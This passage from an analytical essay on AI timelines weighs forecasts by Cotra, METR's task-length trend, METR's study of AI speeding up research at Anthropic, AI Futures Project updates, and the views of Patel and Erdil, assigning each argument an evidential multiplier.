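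One of Cotra's thresholds has already failed. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the 10²⁴ operations she allowed for a human childhood, even before accounting for better methods. She gave this estimate only 5% of the weight, so its failure does little to weaken the rest of her forecast. The other thresholds still depend on judgements like Daniel Kokotajlo's guess, in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, that 10³⁵ operations would probably be enough with 2020 methods.

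Yudkowsky had a separate reason to expect AI sooner. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect a shorter timeline, although existing methods succeeded early and no replacement has appeared. A forecast that considers only one route to AI should predict too late a date on average if other routes could also work.

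The procedure above gives a corrected version of Cotra's model a multiplier of 1.5, because its driver is measured and similar drivers held. Its range of dates should be much wider than the agreement on 2030 suggests.

### Extending the trend in task length

The length of software tasks that AI can finish is a measured outcome, and forecasters can extrapolate it without identifying what causes it to grow. Its growth has sped up, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record.

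The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that error would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

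Forecasters disagree more about how long a task AI must be able to handle. Suppose AI could replace programmers once it handled tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from a working week (40 hours) in November 2026, task length would have to grow 50-fold, or double 5.6 times. AI would reach that length in mid-2028 if task length doubles every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it doubles every seven. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal figure suggests that success on real work requires handling test tasks 33 times as long. If so, the faster trend would take another year and a half.

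Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have used this method to predict when AI could take over programming. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required length from three years to one after a new model impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) acknowledged that perhaps no finite length would be enough. Lenat and Mahoney had the same difficulty in deciding how many facts or characters would be enough.

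In METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A multiplier of 1 seems right for this argument. The growth is well measured, but such trends don't always continue. Some in the audit did, such as Bostrom's for supercomputers, while Kurzweil's for computing per dollar fell short.

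### Models of automated AI research

Yudkowsky had no way to measure self-improvement in 2008, but researchers can now at least try. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal results, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

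The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be:

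1. Overall progress comes from training compute and better methods together. If better methods alone doubled it, they must be arriving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses 2 to 3.
2. Better methods need both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing hasn't grown faster, the work must speed up by the square, or 4 to 9 times.
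3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Her rough figure is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12 in informal reports, but workers often overestimate such effects.

Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting estimate. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same assumptions imply that methods arrive 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. The work then needs to speed up only about threefold, before allowing for used-up ideas. If overall progress is 1.1 times as fast, the work needs to speed up by a factor of less than 1.5. All of these figures are within METR's range.

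The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted the METR result as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define it as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI.

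They supported the new date with several simple models:

| Method | Date for the AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |

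Several of the dates depend on Anthropic employees' reports or on the same METR study, so they are not independent confirmation. Under the sixth step of the procedure, they should share one weight.

The group's August model is also easy to check. It takes AI's speed-up of coding, subtracts 1, and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate until the speed-up reaches 20. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 and the doubling time at five months, so the remainder must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Starting from 1.04, which he considered about the lowest plausible speed-up, would take 8.9 doublings and move the date to the spring of 2030.

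By August each author had chosen weights for three ways of setting the requirement, based on task length, coding speed-up and revenue. Their median dates for AI that could replace a company's programmers were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The ranges differed far more than the medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, while Eli Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. They share a model and most of their data but disagree greatly about what might go wrong.

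Two of Yudkowsky's failed links are barely relevant to this newer argument, which assumes large companies with huge budgets and doesn't require one program's discoveries to stay private. Its most important claim, that AI will keep speeding up research as it improves, hasn't been graded yet, and the 2026 experiments on inventing methods are still evidence against it. A multiplier of 1 is therefore appropriate.

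### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be one of the better-known advocates of longer AI timelines. On the Limitless Podcast, he had suggested a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040. In November 2026, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

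His argument links four main claims: AI already speeds up AI research, AI has become extraordinarily good at well-defined mathematics, AI research resembles that kind of mathematics, and automated research will compress many years of progress into one. For the first claim, he cites the METR study and Anthropic's statement that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

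The third link needs the most scrutiny. Patel points out that mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies care mainly about whether a change makes training cheaper or models better. A machine that tries thousands of ideas without deep theory could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He adds that many researchers knew the transformer's central idea before 2017, and that his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

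But checking a training method can take far more computing power than checking a proof. Small tests take less, but Hutter's assumption that the methods that do best in them will also do best on large computers has already failed. If many good ideas look ordinary in small experiments, AI researchers will have to wait for enough computing power to test them. Patel's argument would be stronger if someone showed that the methods that do best in small tests usually do best in large runs.

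In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he now expects developers to work around or fix this with AI's help. His forecast relies on the METR study, as do those of Cotra and the AI Futures Project, so it should be grouped with theirs and not counted as independent evidence.

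### Bottlenecks and missing abilities

Ege Erdil accepts much of the same evidence but expects slower change. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed new farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. They argued that very capable AI would likewise be one part of a larger transformation.

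In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives 2040 as his median for full automation. He sees a 10 to 20% chance that, within three years, AI improves itself enormously using a roughly fixed supply of computing and data. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts that chance above 50%. Both say the risk is serious enough to need a plan. Erdil also makes predictions that people can soon check. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

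Other arguments for a longer wait make different claims. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become a superhuman engineer and make experiments much easier, without making the models very different in nature. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim about jobs could be true even if human-level AI arrives early.

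Among the critics, Horgan and Dreyfus each named something they thought AI needed, and developers found another way. McCarthy said only that more of the existing methods would not be enough, and his claim held. A present argument that one particular ability must come first should therefore get a multiplier of 2/3. Erdil's argument involves many complementary changes, so a single shortcut would not defeat it. It keeps a multiplier of 1, as does Lambert's.

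| Present argument | Most relevant graded claims | Multiplier | Range of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based computing, with corrected inputs | Computing drives progress (held); thresholds (none held) | 1.5 | Much wider |
| Growing task length | Hardware trends (mixed) | 1 | Wider, because nobody knows the necessary length |
| Automated AI research, including Patel's case | Rapid self-improvement (not yet testable); small tests predict large ones (failed) | 1 for the whole group | Keep a real chance of late dates |
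| Many bottlenecks (Erdil) | Existing methods won't be enough (held); many small improvements (held in part) | 1 | Keep a real chance of early dates |
| One ability must come first | AI needs the neural code or a human body (both failed) | 2/3 | Wider, because researchers may find a substitute |

These multipliers mainly give more weight to arguments with measured drivers and prevent several versions of the same argument from counting separately. They won't settle the dispute between people who expect AI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040.

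### Objections to using the old record

A critic may object that forecasters in 1998 had to guess about machines nobody had built, while forecasters now can test real ones. This is largely correct. If an experiment can measure a causal link directly, its result should replace the comparison with an old forecast. Someone who wants to know how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic should read the METR study and ignore the grades for Yudkowsky's 2008 claims.

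However, nobody can yet measure some links in the causal models, such as how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer, or how well success on checkable problems carries over to open-ended work. Forecasters still estimate these by judgement, as Lenat and Moravec did, and the record of such judgements from that period is poor. Lenat's staff could also measure a real system, but knowing exactly how many facts Cyc contained didn't help them predict when it would learn to read.

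A related objection is that forecasting the next year takes a different skill from forecasting the next thirty. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025, and their forecasts about tests of AI ability were fairly good.

| Question | Before the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
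| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

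The group's forecasts of revenue and public opinion were much less accurate than its forecasts for most of the tests. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error on revenue, but revenue also grew faster than almost anyone expected.

Good short-range forecasts don't show whose long-range forecast to trust. People who expected AI to be able to do every job by 2030 were about as accurate in the short range as people who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by a decade about when full automation will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work. A one-year survey of test scores hardly tests this conversion step.

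Longer scenarios have been somewhat less accurate. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted for 2025. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August their group put it at 70 to 90%. At that pace, most of the scenario's events would happen later than predicted, but by months rather than decades.

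Cotra finished third of the 421 people in the survey. In her 2020 report, she identified the right driver and got spending and prices nearly right, but her median was still about twenty years later than the same kind of model gives with newer data. An error in a growth rate has little effect over one year but compounds over thirty, so success in annual surveys is weak evidence that a forecast for 2040 is accurate.
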